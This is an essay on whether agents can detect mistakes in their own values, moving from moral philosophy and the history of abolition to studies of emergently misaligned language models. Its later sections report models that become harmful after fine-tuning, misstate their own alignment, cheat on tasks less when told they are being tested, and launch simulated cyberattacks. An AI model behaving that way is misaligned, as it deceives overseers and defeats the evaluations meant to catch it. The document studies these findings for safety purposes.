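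Facts about origins are therefore more useful for questioning one value than for questioning all of them at once. Suppose a woman believes that foreigners' interests matter as much as her neighbours', but feels little when foreigners die. If she learns that this indifference helped her ancestors' groups compete, she has a reason to discount it, because she has other values to judge it by. If an argument challenged all her values at once, she would have none left to judge them by, just as Ann has no opinion of Beth once she has set aside her whole moral outlook.

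### What a trained program could infer

A value's origin is much more informative when there is a standard outside the agent's values. For an AI system, one such standard is the values its designers meant it to have. Suppose a company trains 100 clinic programs to serve patients' welfare, and inspectors then find that 30 of them have learned to value ratings instead. A similar but uninspected program from the same training process learns of this result, examines its own values, and finds nothing wrong.

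Finding nothing wrong with its values should not reassure the program, because the 30 faulty programs would find nothing wrong with theirs either. It should still think there is a 30% chance that it is faulty, just as Christensen should doubt his algebra however clear-headed he feels. To improve on that estimate, it needs evidence that is more likely if it is faulty than if it is sound. Suppose that 90% of the faulty programs and 10% of the sound ones cut the dementia ward's budget in their first year. If this program also cut the budget, the odds that it is faulty rise from 3:7 to 27:7, or about 79%.

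Natural selection had no intentions, so no such standard exists for it. A program could in principle work out the chance that it has missed its target, but whether present AI models can do this needs to be tested by experiment.

### The distant spectator

People can look for critics whose values have a different history from their own. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith argued that we can't judge our own feelings and motives unless we look at them from a distance, as an impartial spectator would. He also thought that custom could corrupt the judgement of a whole society. In ancient Greece, parents could leave unwanted newborns outside to die, and Smith noted that the practice was so familiar that even philosophers defended it. An Athenian who consulted other Athenians might have heard few objections.

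The economist Amartya Sen built on this idea in "Open and Closed Impartiality" (2002). Impartiality is closed when the members of a group try to judge fairly but consult only one another. Sen's main example is Rawls's theory, in which people choose principles for their own society without knowing what place they will have in it. This stops them from favouring themselves, but it may do nothing about a prejudice they all share. Under open impartiality, the group also considers outsiders' views. Sen wants these views examined because they may expose a local prejudice that nobody in the group has noticed, but he doesn't propose that outsiders decide the matter.

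When critics share a bias, several of them provide little more evidence than one. The same is true of a person's own judgements when they have a single cause. If an agent is 95% confident in a value, disagreement from three independent critics who are each right 80% of the time would lower its confidence to about 23%. If the three were repeating what the same teacher told them, they would lower it only to 83%, the same as one critic would. Likewise, the administrator learns little from the support of ten colleagues if all of them receive a bonus for high ratings.

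The best critic is distant from the suspected bias but close to the agent in most other ways. A more distant spectator may misunderstand local conditions or have prejudices of her own, and if her values are as far from the agent's as Caligula's are from ours, the agent will have no independent reason to trust her. The Greek geographer Strabo reported that the Egyptians reared every child that was born. An Athenian father could have had a useful conversation with an Egyptian who loved his own children, respected the gods and kept his promises, but was horrified that Athenians abandoned some of their newborns.

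### Whose disagreement should count most?

Some disagreements are not evidence that a value is wrong, because they are about facts. Vavova gives the example of two people who disagree about the death penalty only because one thinks it deters murder. Of the other disagreements, she thinks surprising ones are stronger evidence. People expect disagreement about euthanasia, so they should already be less certain about it. If a friend who shares most of your values rejects one you thought obvious, you have learned something new.

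Similarity between the people who disagree matters for anti-realists as well. If a value is mistaken when its holder would reject it after ideal reflection, then the opinion of a very similar person who has reflected longer is a good clue to what the holder would conclude.

A critic's stake in a question is a reason for suspicion when it would have produced the same opinion whatever the truth was, but it is no reason to ignore what the critic has seen. A rule that discounted everyone with something to gain would rightly discount slave traders, but it would also discount slaves, who had more at stake than anyone. Slaves knew what slavery was like, so their testimony was direct evidence about it, not just a sign of how reliable other people's judgement was. Similarly, if the family of a man in a coma want more money for his care, the bedsores they have seen are still evidence about how he is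 being treated.

Dissent can be especially strong evidence when it goes against the critic's own interests. Suppose some administrators get a bonus for high ratings. If ratings weren't all that mattered, 20% of them would admit it, and if ratings were all that mattered, 1% would mistakenly deny it. A colleague who was 95% sure that ratings are all that matters should become only 96% sure when one of these administrators agrees, but should fall to about 49% when one disagrees. He has to estimate the 20% and 1% himself, but he can base them partly on what he knows about how money affects people's judgement of other things.

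The administrator could probably find such a critic among his colleagues, but Caligula is unlikely to find one anywhere, because anyone with values close enough to his to earn his trust will approve of torture. He can treat everyone else's objections as a sign that he is right.

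## How can criticism move someone who rejects its premises?

An agent that gives no weight to a critic's disagreement might still listen to her arguments, but it is hard to see how premises drawn from either the agent's standards or the critic's could overturn a terminal value. Suppose the nurse who runs the dementia ward wants the administrator who cares only about ratings to pay for staff to turn the man in the coma. She could argue from his standards that visitors who see bedsores give the clinic low ratings. If he believes her, he will pay, but he will still care only about ratings, and he will stop paying if the visitors stop coming. Or she could argue from her own standards that the man's pain matters in itself. The administrator can agree that her conclusion follows from this premise and still see no reason to accept the premise.

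### Internal and external reasons

The English philosopher Bernard Williams drew the distinction behind this puzzle in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979). A person has an internal reason to do something if he could decide to do it by reasoning soundly from motives he already has, including his desires, loyalties and emotional reactions. An external reason would apply to him whatever his motives were. As Millgram explains the distinction, an argument is external if it relies on someone else's motives or claims about what is important.

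Williams's example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. Williams accepted that a moving speech might change Owen's mind. But believers in external reasons have to show that Owen could acquire the new motive by thinking correctly and seeing that he had a reason all along. Williams doubted that anyone could reason his way to a motive that none of his existing motives supported.

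Williams's account still leaves room for criticism, because a person can have an internal reason without noticing it, and sound reasoning can include correcting false beliefs and vividly imagining what something would be like. If the administrator would be angry at a hospital that neglected his own mother, he may have an internal reason to help the man in the coma, even if he would deny it today. Caligula has no internal reason to stop, so on Williams's view his victims can't truthfully tell him that he has a reason to, though they can truthfully call him cruel.

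### The trusted critic

Fisch and Benbaji (2011), in *The view from within*, accept that criticism can't convince people to change their norms, but argue that exposure to trusted critics can rationally motivate them to do so. They think checks for consistency and clarity only tidy up "what is essentially already there".

On their account, the critic's outlook should differ from that of the person she criticises, but not too much. She argues from premises that his position rules out. Because he trusts her, he hears her criticisms almost as if they were his own, and he may lose track of which premises are hers. This leaves him ambivalent about norms he used to take for granted, and a new outlook can emerge that keeps what was worth keeping in the old one.

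Suppose the administrator has worked with the nurse for ten years and relies on her judgement. She keeps talking about the man in the coma as someone the clinic is failing. One day, in a meeting, he catches himself describing a budget as failing the man, although by his own principle the clinic has failed nobody. He hasn't accepted an argument, but he now has two conflicting ways of looking at the budget. She has changed what he reasons from, whereas her disagreement could only change how confident he was when he treated it as evidence.

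### Why should he give way?

Millgram is sympathetic to this proposal but thinks it underrates criticism from inside. In his experience, most positions, including his own, are shoddy and cannot be defended under close questioning. He also recalls Nietzsche's idea that values tend to overcome themselves, as when someone whose education made her intellectually honest begins to question the value of honesty. Millgram suspects that positions look immovable mainly because people refuse to examine them. Euthyphro, for example, was not convinced by Socrates' questions about piety, and he ended the conversation by saying he was late for an appointment.

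Millgram's view is encouraging, but someone still has to challenge the position, and if it fails, it can be revised in more than one way.

Millgram doesn't think reflective equilibrium can replace outside criticism, because the method is justified only in some subjects. It suits grammar because people use language to communicate. English speakers couldn't all be wrong about English grammar without noticing, so a theory of grammar has to agree with most of their judgements. He thinks it also suits Rawls's political theory, since institutions are stable only if they seem reasonable to the people who live under them. It doesn't suit physics. The physicists who developed quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, didn't try to fit anyone's intuitions, because a theory can be true even if people find it unnatural.

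Whether the method suits terminal values therefore depends on what makes a value mistaken. If a clinic's policy only has to be acceptable to its staff and patients, their judgements have some of the authority that speakers have over grammar. But if the man's pain matters whatever anyone thinks, everyone at the clinic could reach equilibrium and still be wrong about him.

Millgram mainly objects that Fisch and Benbaji describe a process that works but never argue that it is rational. The administrator's position commits him to rejecting the nurse's premises, so when he starts to use them he seems to be making a mistake. Millgram compares him to someone who picks up a partner's opinions and tastes. After a break-up, the person's old preferences in films and music often return, and people naturally describe this as remembering who they are. Similarly, some Germans gave up Nazi or Communist views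 only because their surroundings wouldn't tolerate them, and returned to those views when the pressure eased, though many others gave them up because events had discredited them. Millgram expects a change to last only if the person understands it as legitimate.

This test helps identify changes that were only accommodation, but it can't show that a lasting change was for the better. A recruit who learns contempt for outsiders from friends he trusts may keep it for life and regard it as part of growing up.

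### The robot scientists

Millgram tries to supply the missing argument with a thought experiment. A "mad metascientist" wants to automate his research, so he loads a supercomputer with the best science textbooks and programs it to remove the inconsistencies first. There are so many that it never gets past this step. He then builds many robots and gives each one a single textbook. Each robot searches its own beliefs, goals and standards for contradictions, investigates any it finds, and moves on to the next.

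A robot works to resolve contradictions among its views, so it stops discovering anything once it reaches reflective equilibrium. The metascientist could restart it by copying in a few views from its neighbours (robots that already share most of its views), which would create new contradictions. He would give each imported view a random number between 0 and 1. At 1, the robot treats the view as fully its own and has to make it consistent with the rest, while at 0 it only entertains the view, as people do when they daydream. Numbers in between represent ambivalence.

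The story is meant to change how we think about the line between internal and external criticism. A person who believes both a claim and its denial is irrational and has to revise something, but two people who believe one each merely disagree. Millgram suggests that we can think of a person as the owner of a set of views small enough to keep consistent. Dividing views among people this way solves an engineering problem, and the solution can be improved. If experiments showed that robots did better when their boundaries blurred from time to time, people would have a reason to adopt the same practice. Taking on a trusted critic's premises would then be part of reasoning well, and reaching equilibrium would be a signal to look for someone who disagrees. Millgram adds that a person whose theory fits together in every part is often a crank.

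However, Millgram points out that the metascientist can't tell whether the procedure is any good without some way to judge its results. This is a serious difficulty for terminal values. Suppose the former nurse who came to put patients' welfare first has reached equilibrium, and then takes in some views from colleagues who care only about ratings. The procedure unsettles her better values just as it would unsettle their worse ones. If she ends up agreeing with them, an observer who cares only about ratings will conclude that the procedure works. Millgram would judge results by whether they solve problems, but he recognizes that this requires giving up the idea that a problem always depends on a goal someone already has. Importing a neighbour's views can free a stuck agent without showing which values it should adopt.

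### Criticism without outside standards

A critic might try to avoid these difficulties by using no premises of her own. Immanent critique, a tradition that goes back to Hegel and Marx, aims to criticise a society without appealing to outside standards. Fraser (2023) argues in *The Limits of Immanent Critique* that this can't be done.

Two eighteenth-century feminists argued for women's education in different ways. Mary Wollstonecraft appealed to standards her readers already held, arguing that educated women would be better wives and mothers. Olympe de Gouges argued that women were men's equals, which required her readers to adopt a new standard. The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi hopes that immanent critics, who start from a society's own standards, can also develop new ones by finding ideals that undermine themselves in practice. For example, a society might hold that talent should determine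 success and that unequal rewards are fair if they result from talent. But successful people pass on their advantages to their children, so birth eventually matters more than talent again. A critic who understands why this ideal fails could then design a better one.

Fraser's first objection is that only agents have to be coherent. She imagines three experts who vote on whether carbon emissions are above a certain level, whether emissions above that level would cause a certain amount of warming, and whether that much warming will happen. One expert says yes to all three questions, another says yes only to the first, and the last says yes only to the second. Each expert is consistent, but by majority vote the panel accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Fraser thinks the panel is irrational, but that nothing would be wrong if three members of the public gave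 the same answers in an opinion poll, because they wouldn't be acting together as an agent. She thinks a whole society is more like the people in the poll.

The administrator is an agent, so he can't use this objection as an excuse, but another of Fraser's arguments applies to him. Suppose someone adopts, for no reason, a rule against wearing matching socks, and one morning puts on a matching pair. She has a reason not to hold the rule while breaking it. But she could either change her socks or drop the rule, and the conflict gives her no reason to choose one over the other. Fraser concludes that accepting a standard gives someone a reason to follow it only if she had a reason to accept it.

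In the same way, the nurse can show the administrator that his policy conflicts with how he would feel if a hospital neglected his mother. He could resolve the conflict by helping the man in the coma, or by deciding that his feelings about his mother are sentimental. To explain why he should help the man, the nurse has to make a claim about what matters, which the administrator may reject. Fraser suggests that critics could keep looking for contradictions as long as they stop claiming that this gives their criticism all its authority. When people ask her what critics should do instead, she says she does not know.

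### Turning against the slave trade

John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", had once captained a slave ship. He was deeply religious and had no scruples about buying, selling and torturing people. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, which discusses a lecture by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, he came to look back on this with horror only later in life, when the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge the trade seriously. His pamphlet *Thoughts Upon the African Slave Trade* opens with Christ's instruction to treat others as we would want them to treat us, a verse that had been in his Bible throughout his years at sea.

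Ryrie (2022) describes Protestants who were deeply uneasy about the slave trade but for decades thought it was their duty to work with it as a fact of life, because rejecting it seemed too costly, too eccentric or even cowardly.

In "Moral Bias and Corrective Practices" (2015), Anderson argues that principles such as the golden rule did not settle the American debate over slavery, because people disagreed about how they applied. Reflective equilibrium did not clearly favour the white abolitionists either, since they shared racist and authoritarian premises with their opponents. In a 2018 interview on the Examining Ethics podcast, *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, she gives the example of the French philosopher Condorcet, who demanded immediate equal rights for women. He recognized that slavery also violated people's rights, but he proposed a plan under which most people born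 into slavery in his day would have waited decades for their freedom.

HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how quickly the British campaign against the slave trade spread. Within a few years, people were learning about the horrors of the trade and of plantation life from pamphlets, sermons and pictures. Local groups petitioned Parliament, and people of different classes and religions boycotted sugar grown by slaves. A backlash against the French Revolution stalled the movement, but persistent activists and the resistance of enslaved people revived it. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833.

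On Anderson's account, critics supplied at least three things that private reflection had not:

- **Evidence against convenient beliefs.** American slaveholders claimed that slaves were better off than free workers in the North. But slaves kept escaping to the North, and free workers did not go south and ask to be enslaved.
- **Pressure that was hard to ignore.** Powerful people can listen to an argument and carry on as before. Boycotts, escapes and other resistance made this harder.
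- **Experience of alternatives.** Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, treats the labour systems that followed slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments. Freed people disputed the terms of their work, which helped to shape how these societies understood freedom.

The evidence should have mattered to anyone who claimed to care whether slaves were content. Pressure is harder to assess. Anderson thinks morality consists of principles people can will together, so for her, mass refusal is strong evidence against a practice. Someone who disagrees could reply that pressure changes what people do without showing them that they were wrong. Pressure can also serve bad causes, and the University of Bath article notes that social movements can be reactionary.

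It is also uncertain how much of the change was due to criticism. According to 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown observes that people questioned slavery in many civilisations, and slaves sometimes attacked it, but no lasting moral campaign against it succeeded before the British one. Something besides criticism must have been different in Britain. In Asterisk's *making sense of moral change*, Brown traces the campaign's timing to the American Revolution and its aftermath, which created new political and moral values.

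Newton's change of mind partly fits Fisch and Benbaji's account, since many of the abolitionists were fellow Christians whom he had reason to trust. But he already accepted their most important premise, the golden rule, and they led him to apply it to people he had left out. Williams could say that Newton had an internal reason to stop trading in slaves all along. The case is therefore less useful for explaining how criticism can move someone who rejects its premises, though it suggests that complete disagreement about premises is rarer than it looks.

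### Could an agent simulate its critics?

An agent might try to get the benefits of criticism by imagining what its critics would say. This can work well for finding arguments, because an objection's merit doesn't depend on who thought of it. Anderson has less confidence in imagined reactions. In the Examining Ethics interview, she points out that people often regret decisions they made carefully and with all the relevant information. She thinks merely imagining a decision is even less reliable, because we don't take it as seriously.

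Language models have learned from the writing of far more people than anyone could meet, so they might make better simulated critics. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, distinguishes three levels of success. A model might copy the words a group uses, match its average survey answers, or reproduce how its members weigh conflicting interests and disagree with one another. Only the last would make it a serious simulation. To test for it, Neuman would give the same moral dilemmas to real people and to simulated versions of them, then compare their reasons and the range of their answers as well as the averages. He would include people who don't fit a single stereotype, such as poor conservatives and wealthy women. The simulations may still be unreliable because well-off, literate people have written more of the text that models learn from, while marginalised groups may appear mainly in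 outsiders' descriptions.

Even if an agent could simulate its critics perfectly, it would still have to decide how much weight to give each one. Suppose the administrator asks a model to simulate four people's reactions to a cut in the budget for unconscious patients. The nurse and the comatose man's sister object, while an accountant and a satisfied outpatient approve. If he counts all four equally, half the weight is against the cut. If he weights them by how many survey forms people like them return, the two objectors might get only 5% of the weight. He would then be dismissing their objections because of the same value that led him to propose the cut. Neuman points out that voices could also be weighted by vulnerability, expertise or past exclusion, and argues that no choice of weights is neutral.

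The administrator also uses his own standards to decide which real people to listen to. But the man's sister can come to his office uninvited, tell him about bedsores that the records leave out, and object when he misunderstands her. A simulated sister appears only when he asks for her, and her answers draw only on the model's training and what he has told it. Neuman calls consulting a model in place of the people affected "technocratic ventriloquism". He thinks simulations can help policymakers anticipate objections, but that those people must be able to correct them and challenge the weights.

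Simulation is riskiest in the cases where the administrator most needs it, such as that of the man in the coma. He can't say that a simulation has got him wrong, so the people who know him have to check it.

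## Can present AI models tell when their values have gone wrong?

To find out whether an AI model can notice that its values have gone wrong, researchers need a model they already know to be damaged. Since 2025 they have had a reliable way to make one. Jan Betley and his colleagues fine-tuned well-behaved language models, which means they trained them further, on a narrow set of answers containing code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give toxic answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming.

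Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when its behavior conflicts with what its developers intended, and here the misalignment emerges from training that seems largely unrelated to it. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when Betley's team used secure code, or insecure code framed as educational. So the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the effect. What the examples implied about an assistant that would hand over such code without being asked seems to have mattered.

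Researchers also still have the undamaged model, so they can compare how the two versions behave and how each describes itself.

### Models that rate themselves as harmful

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) made this comparison in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, using three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned one copy of each size on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, and another on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. Then they tried to repair the models by retraining the trivia models on the right answers and the code models on secure code.

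The test for harmfulness used 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice. Each model answered every prompt ten times. Another model scored the answers, and only the most harmful answer to each prompt counted.

The models also rated themselves on six pairs of traits, such as good or evil and honest or dishonest, without seeing any examples of their own behaviour. The researchers asked for these ratings in four ways:

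- The model chose one of two words, such as "good" or "evil".
- It placed itself on a scale from 0 to 10.
- It rated how well a statement about its character described it, from 1 to 5.
- It read a rule such as "Harmless agents always answer in French. Harmful agents always answer in German", and then answered an unrelated question.

The models rated their own misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1. Their average rating was 0.04 before the damage, 0.53 after it and 0.19 after the researchers retrained them. The averages for each kind of training, across the three model sizes, were as follows.

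| | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| After wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Trivia models after retraining | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Code models after retraining | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Across all 15 models, measured harmfulness correlated strongly with self-rating, at 0.79, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models in the same order. Nobody had told the models that their training was harmful, and the trivia questions did not mention good, evil or AI.

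The self-ratings were much less reliable for judging whether the repair had worked. After retraining, the smallest trivia model's self-rated misalignment fell from 0.65 to 0.14, but its measured harmfulness fell only from 0.73 to 0.60. The smallest code model's self-rating also improved, from 0.35 to 0.23, while its harmfulness hardly changed. A developer who relied on these self-ratings would have thought the damage was mostly gone.

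The models' self-ratings also depended on how the researchers asked. The trivia models rated themselves most harmful when they chose between two words and least harmful when they gave a number. Vaugrante and colleagues therefore averaged the results of the four methods. They recommend self-ratings only as a supplement to tests of behaviour, partly because a model capable of deception could give false ones.

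### Models that identify as harmless

Two months later, one of the same researchers helped to show that the link between harmfulness and self-rating does not always hold. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad examples. Each resulting model then read 150 pairs of descriptions, one of a clearly aligned AI system and one of a clearly misaligned system, and chose the one it resembled more.

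The models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports chose the misaligned description in 96–100% of runs. The models trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time. Yet when the researchers counted only the worst of ten answers to each question, 65% of the code model's answers were harmful, as were 97% of the security model's and 92% of the legal model's. The figures for the financial, medical and sports models were 87–93%, so the security and legal models were about as harmful as the models that chose the misaligned description.

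The code, security and legal models did report some misalignment when they rated themselves using the four methods from the GPT-4.1 study. Their misalignment scores were between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. These scores are close to the average of 0.38 for the GPT-4.1 code models, so the two studies conflict less than they first appear to. But a safety monitor that asked these models to choose between the two descriptions would have passed all three.

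In another test, each model saw one of its own answers beside an invented answer of the opposite kind, and chose which one it would be more likely to give. The financial model picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was very harmful, but did no better than guessing when its answer was harmless. The code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless and 14% when it was very harmful.

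These figures mostly show what sort of answer each model associates with itself, and they don't show that either model recognises its own work. A model that always picked the harmless answer would be right whenever its own answer was harmless and wrong whenever it was harmful, and the code model came close to doing this. If half of its answers had been harmless and half very harmful, it would have picked its own about 56% of the time, barely better than chance.

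Weckauff and colleagues also looked at the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They found one direction in these numbers that separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and another that separated self-ratings as misaligned from self-ratings as aligned. The two directions were nearly at right angles in every model, which suggests that the model represents its harmful behaviour and its self-assessment separately. That would explain how one could change without the other. But it can't explain why self-ratings failed to match behaviour only in the code, security and legal models, because the directions were just as separate in the financial model, where self-ratings matched behaviour closely.

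The researchers call the activation results preliminary. They found a similar but less sharp split between the two groups in a second model, Llama 3.1 70B. They don't know which features of the training examples cause the split. They also warn that a model may choose a description for its surface features rather than because it identifies with the system described. Both GPT-4.1 and Qwen 2.5 are well behind the leading models of late 2026, which may be better or worse at describing themselves.

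### What a self-rating could mean

A harmful model may rate itself as harmful without having detected an error in its own values. There are at least two simpler explanations for such a rating.

One possibility is that the model is comparing itself with a public standard. The administrator who cares only about ratings could accurately say that most nurses would call him callous, and he might add that the nurses are sentimental. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about what people consider harmful, so it could likewise rate its own harmfulness accurately without treating harm as a reason to change. "Misaligned" is an especially easy word for it to accept in this way, since the word only means that the model differs from what its developers wanted.

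The other explanation is that the model is playing a role. Weckauff and colleagues draw on the persona selection model, a theory from researchers at Anthropic. According to this theory, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character in early training, and later training selects one of them to be the assistant. Examples of an assistant giving dangerous advice are evidence that the assistant is malicious, so training on them strengthens its malicious traits. If someone then asks the model whether it is misaligned, it answers as a malicious assistant would, so it can admit to being misaligned without examining itself.

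Some of the damaged GPT-4.1 models' answers do sound like a script. When the researchers asked the trivia models what they would do if nobody controlled them, the models gave answers such as "World Domination" and "To create chaos", which are the usual goals of evil computers in films.

Self-ratings can also change when behaviour doesn't. Weckauff and colleagues trained some models to claim that they were conscious before training them on bad advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models that had received only the bad advice, but gave almost the same share of harmful answers.

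Self-reports have some value under either explanation. If a value error is a departure from what the designers intended, then a model that correctly rates itself as misaligned has found one, just as the clinic program could find its error by reading its design notes. A self-report may even contain information that nobody can see by reading it. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned an undamaged GPT-4.1 on what a damaged copy had written about itself, and the undamaged model became misaligned too. Fine-tuning on an undamaged copy's writing about itself had no similar effect.

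But a model can recognize that it differs from its designers' intention without judging its own standard to be wrong. Vaugrante and colleagues found some evidence on this by asking the models what they would prefer in imaginary situations. One question was whether a model would avoid harmful side effects as far as possible or accept them when this served its goals. The original models almost never chose the bad option, while the trivia models chose it about 90% of the time. If the trivia models had regarded their harmfulness as a mistake, we would expect them to have usually chosen the other option. Instead, they seem able to describe themselves accurately as harmful and still see no reason to change.

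In a questionnaire about moral opinions, the code models endorsed caring for others almost as strongly as the original models did. On a scale from −0.5 (strongest endorsement) to 0.5 (strongest rejection), the code models scored −0.37, the original models −0.43 and the trivia models 0.15. It would be rash to conclude that the code models had kept a standard by which to criticise themselves, because their results on the questionnaire were inconsistent and they sometimes answered questions about other subjects with computer code. A person who gave harmful advice, admitted to being harmful and still thought that people should care for one another would seem to have kept such a standard.

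A better test, which neither study ran, would check whether a model acts on its self-rating. For example, a model that judged its own standard to be wrong might ask for retraining or warn the user not to rely on its advice.

### Do these models have terminal values?

It is also unclear whether these models have terminal values at all. They have no explicit utility function to inspect, and a harmful answer could come from a habit, a role or a misunderstanding as easily as from a desire to cause harm.

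The philosopher Agolli discusses the same difficulty for beliefs in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026). A language model may write that a piece of software is unsafe and then, when asked about its evidence, write that its analysis doesn't justify this conclusion. These statements don't by themselves show that the model has conflicting beliefs, because it may only be responding to two different prompts. To count as a belief, the first claim would have to function as one, for example by serving as a premise in the model's later reasoning and guiding what it does.

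A similar requirement seems reasonable for terminal values. A model that valued harm for its own sake should pursue it in many situations, including unfamiliar ones, even when the question is rephrased or the harm serves no other goal. Emergent misalignment meets part of this requirement. A model that learns wrong answers to trivia questions and then recommends intimidation in personal relationships has learned something more general than getting facts wrong.

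On the other hand, the damaged models were erratic. In every Qwen model, the share of harmful answers was higher when the researchers counted the worst of ten answers to each question than when they took just one. So a model often gave both harmless and harmful answers to the same question, which is odd for an agent with a settled aim. The models also answered questions rather than carrying out plans, so they had little opportunity to show what they would pursue.

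It therefore seems safest to say that the training damaged these models' dispositions, and to leave open whether those dispositions are terminal values. Systems that act on their own over long tasks may provide better evidence, though what they say can also differ from what they do. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that a leading Anthropic model frequently launched cyberattacks in simulated tests, even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that the attacks would harm real people.

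### When a conclusion and a self-assessment conflict

Agolli argues that giving priority to a model's self-assessment when it conflicts with the rest of what the model does can make the model worse at correcting its mistakes.

Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgement. An agent is epistemically akratic when it believes something while also believing that its evidence doesn't justify the belief. In Agolli's example, an AI agent studies some software and concludes, by sound reasoning, that an attacker could exploit it. A reliable evaluator then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, although it can't point to a mistake. The warning is higher-order evidence, and in this case it is misleading. The agent accepts the warning when assessing its own reasoning but keeps its conclusion.

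To see whether the agent should have given way, Agolli imagines 1,000 conclusions that have received such a warning. The reasoning was sound in 100 cases and defective in 900. An agent gains one point for keeping a sound conclusion, loses one for keeping a defective one, and scores nothing for giving one up. Giving up every conclusion scores 0, while keeping them all scores 100 − 900 = −800. If these were the only options, deferring to the warnings would clearly be best.

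Now suppose the agent also has an internal signal, something like a feeling of confidence, which is present in 95 of the sound cases and 45 of the defective ones. If it keeps only the conclusions that come with the signal, it scores 95 − 45 = 50. Its self-assessment can't use this signal and relies on a separate check, which classifies 920 of the 1,000 conclusions correctly.

The agent keeps 140 conclusions, and its self-assessment divides them like this:

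| | Sound | Defective |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by the self-assessment | 38 | 1 |
| Rejected by the self-assessment | 57 | 44 |

If the self-assessment had a veto, the agent would lose all 101 disputed conclusions, and its score would fall from 50 to 37. The self-assessment is right 92% of the time overall, but wrong about 57 of these 101, the only conclusions a veto would affect. The agent disagrees with its self-assessment only when the signal is present, and the signal is usually a sign of good reasoning, so the self-assessment is wrong more often in these disagreements than it is overall.

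The self-assessment is still useful. Nearly half of the disputed conclusions are defective, compared with one in 39 of the approved ones. Suppose the agent has to report its conclusions, reports are scored in the same way, and a check that deducts 0.2 points would reveal whether the reasoning was sound. Reporting all 101 disputed conclusions unchecked would score 57 − 44 = 13. Checking them first and reporting only the sound ones would score 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. Agolli concludes that a negative self-assessment should prompt an investigation but shouldn't automatically overrule the conclusion.

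In another case, giving way would be right. An auditing agent concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries have the same identifier, although identifiers in this ledger are not unique. In its self-assessment, the agent correctly judges the conclusion unsupported, but it keeps the conclusion anyway. The conflict alone is not enough to distinguish this agent from the one that studied the software.

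Agolli shows this with two groups of agents. Each group keeps 140 of 1,000 conclusions but rejects all 140 in its self-assessments. A veto based on those self-assessments would lower the score from 50 to 0 in one group, where 95 of the 140 are sound, and raise it from −50 to 0 in the other, where only 45 are. A rule based only on how often conclusions and self-assessments conflict would have to treat the two groups alike and would be wrong about one of them. Training an agent to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree has the same weakness, because the agent could learn to approve whatever it already believes.

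The figures are invented, and Agolli acknowledges that nobody has shown that any current system has such a signal. The nearest evidence comes from Hadas Orgad and colleagues, who found that a simple program reading a language model's internal states separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones better than the model itself did. The program scored 0.85 and the model 0.74, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the study tested whether answers were correct, and a model can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning.

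Agolli's argument concerns beliefs, but the same problem arises with the Qwen model that learned from insecure code. It identifies with the aligned description even though it gives harmful answers. Its developers could remove the conflict by making its answers harmless, or by teaching it to describe itself as misaligned, which would make it more honest but no safer. Training that rewarded coherence between its answers would favour the better repair only if the model already leaned that way. The software dispute is also easier to settle, because an investigator can try to break into the program. The Qwen model's developers need a standard of harm from outside the conflict to decide whether to change its answers or its self-description.

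Some damaged models also show no obvious conflict between their behaviour, preferences and self-ratings. The largest GPT-4.1 trivia model gave the most harmful answers of any model in that study, chose the bad option in 97% of the imaginary situations and rated itself as misaligned. A check that relied only on such conflicts might never flag a model like this.

For these reasons, developers have to test behaviour directly. Such tests become less informative when models suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models that recognise evaluations and change their behaviour as a result, and the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a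 small experiment, which it calls very tentative, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

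## Does this count against giving one AI final authority?

Suppose the clinic's board is deciding whether to make the program's budgets final, so that no doctor, patient or board member could overturn them or change the program later. One argument against this is that if the program's terminal value is mistaken, the program probably won't detect the error itself, and if nobody else can correct it, the mistake could last as long as the program does. So the board should keep critics who are independent of the program and have the power to correct it.

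This conclusion needs four more premises:

- The program is reasonably likely to have a value error.
- The critics would notice the error.
- Their correction would make things better.
- Waiting for the critics costs less than the error would.

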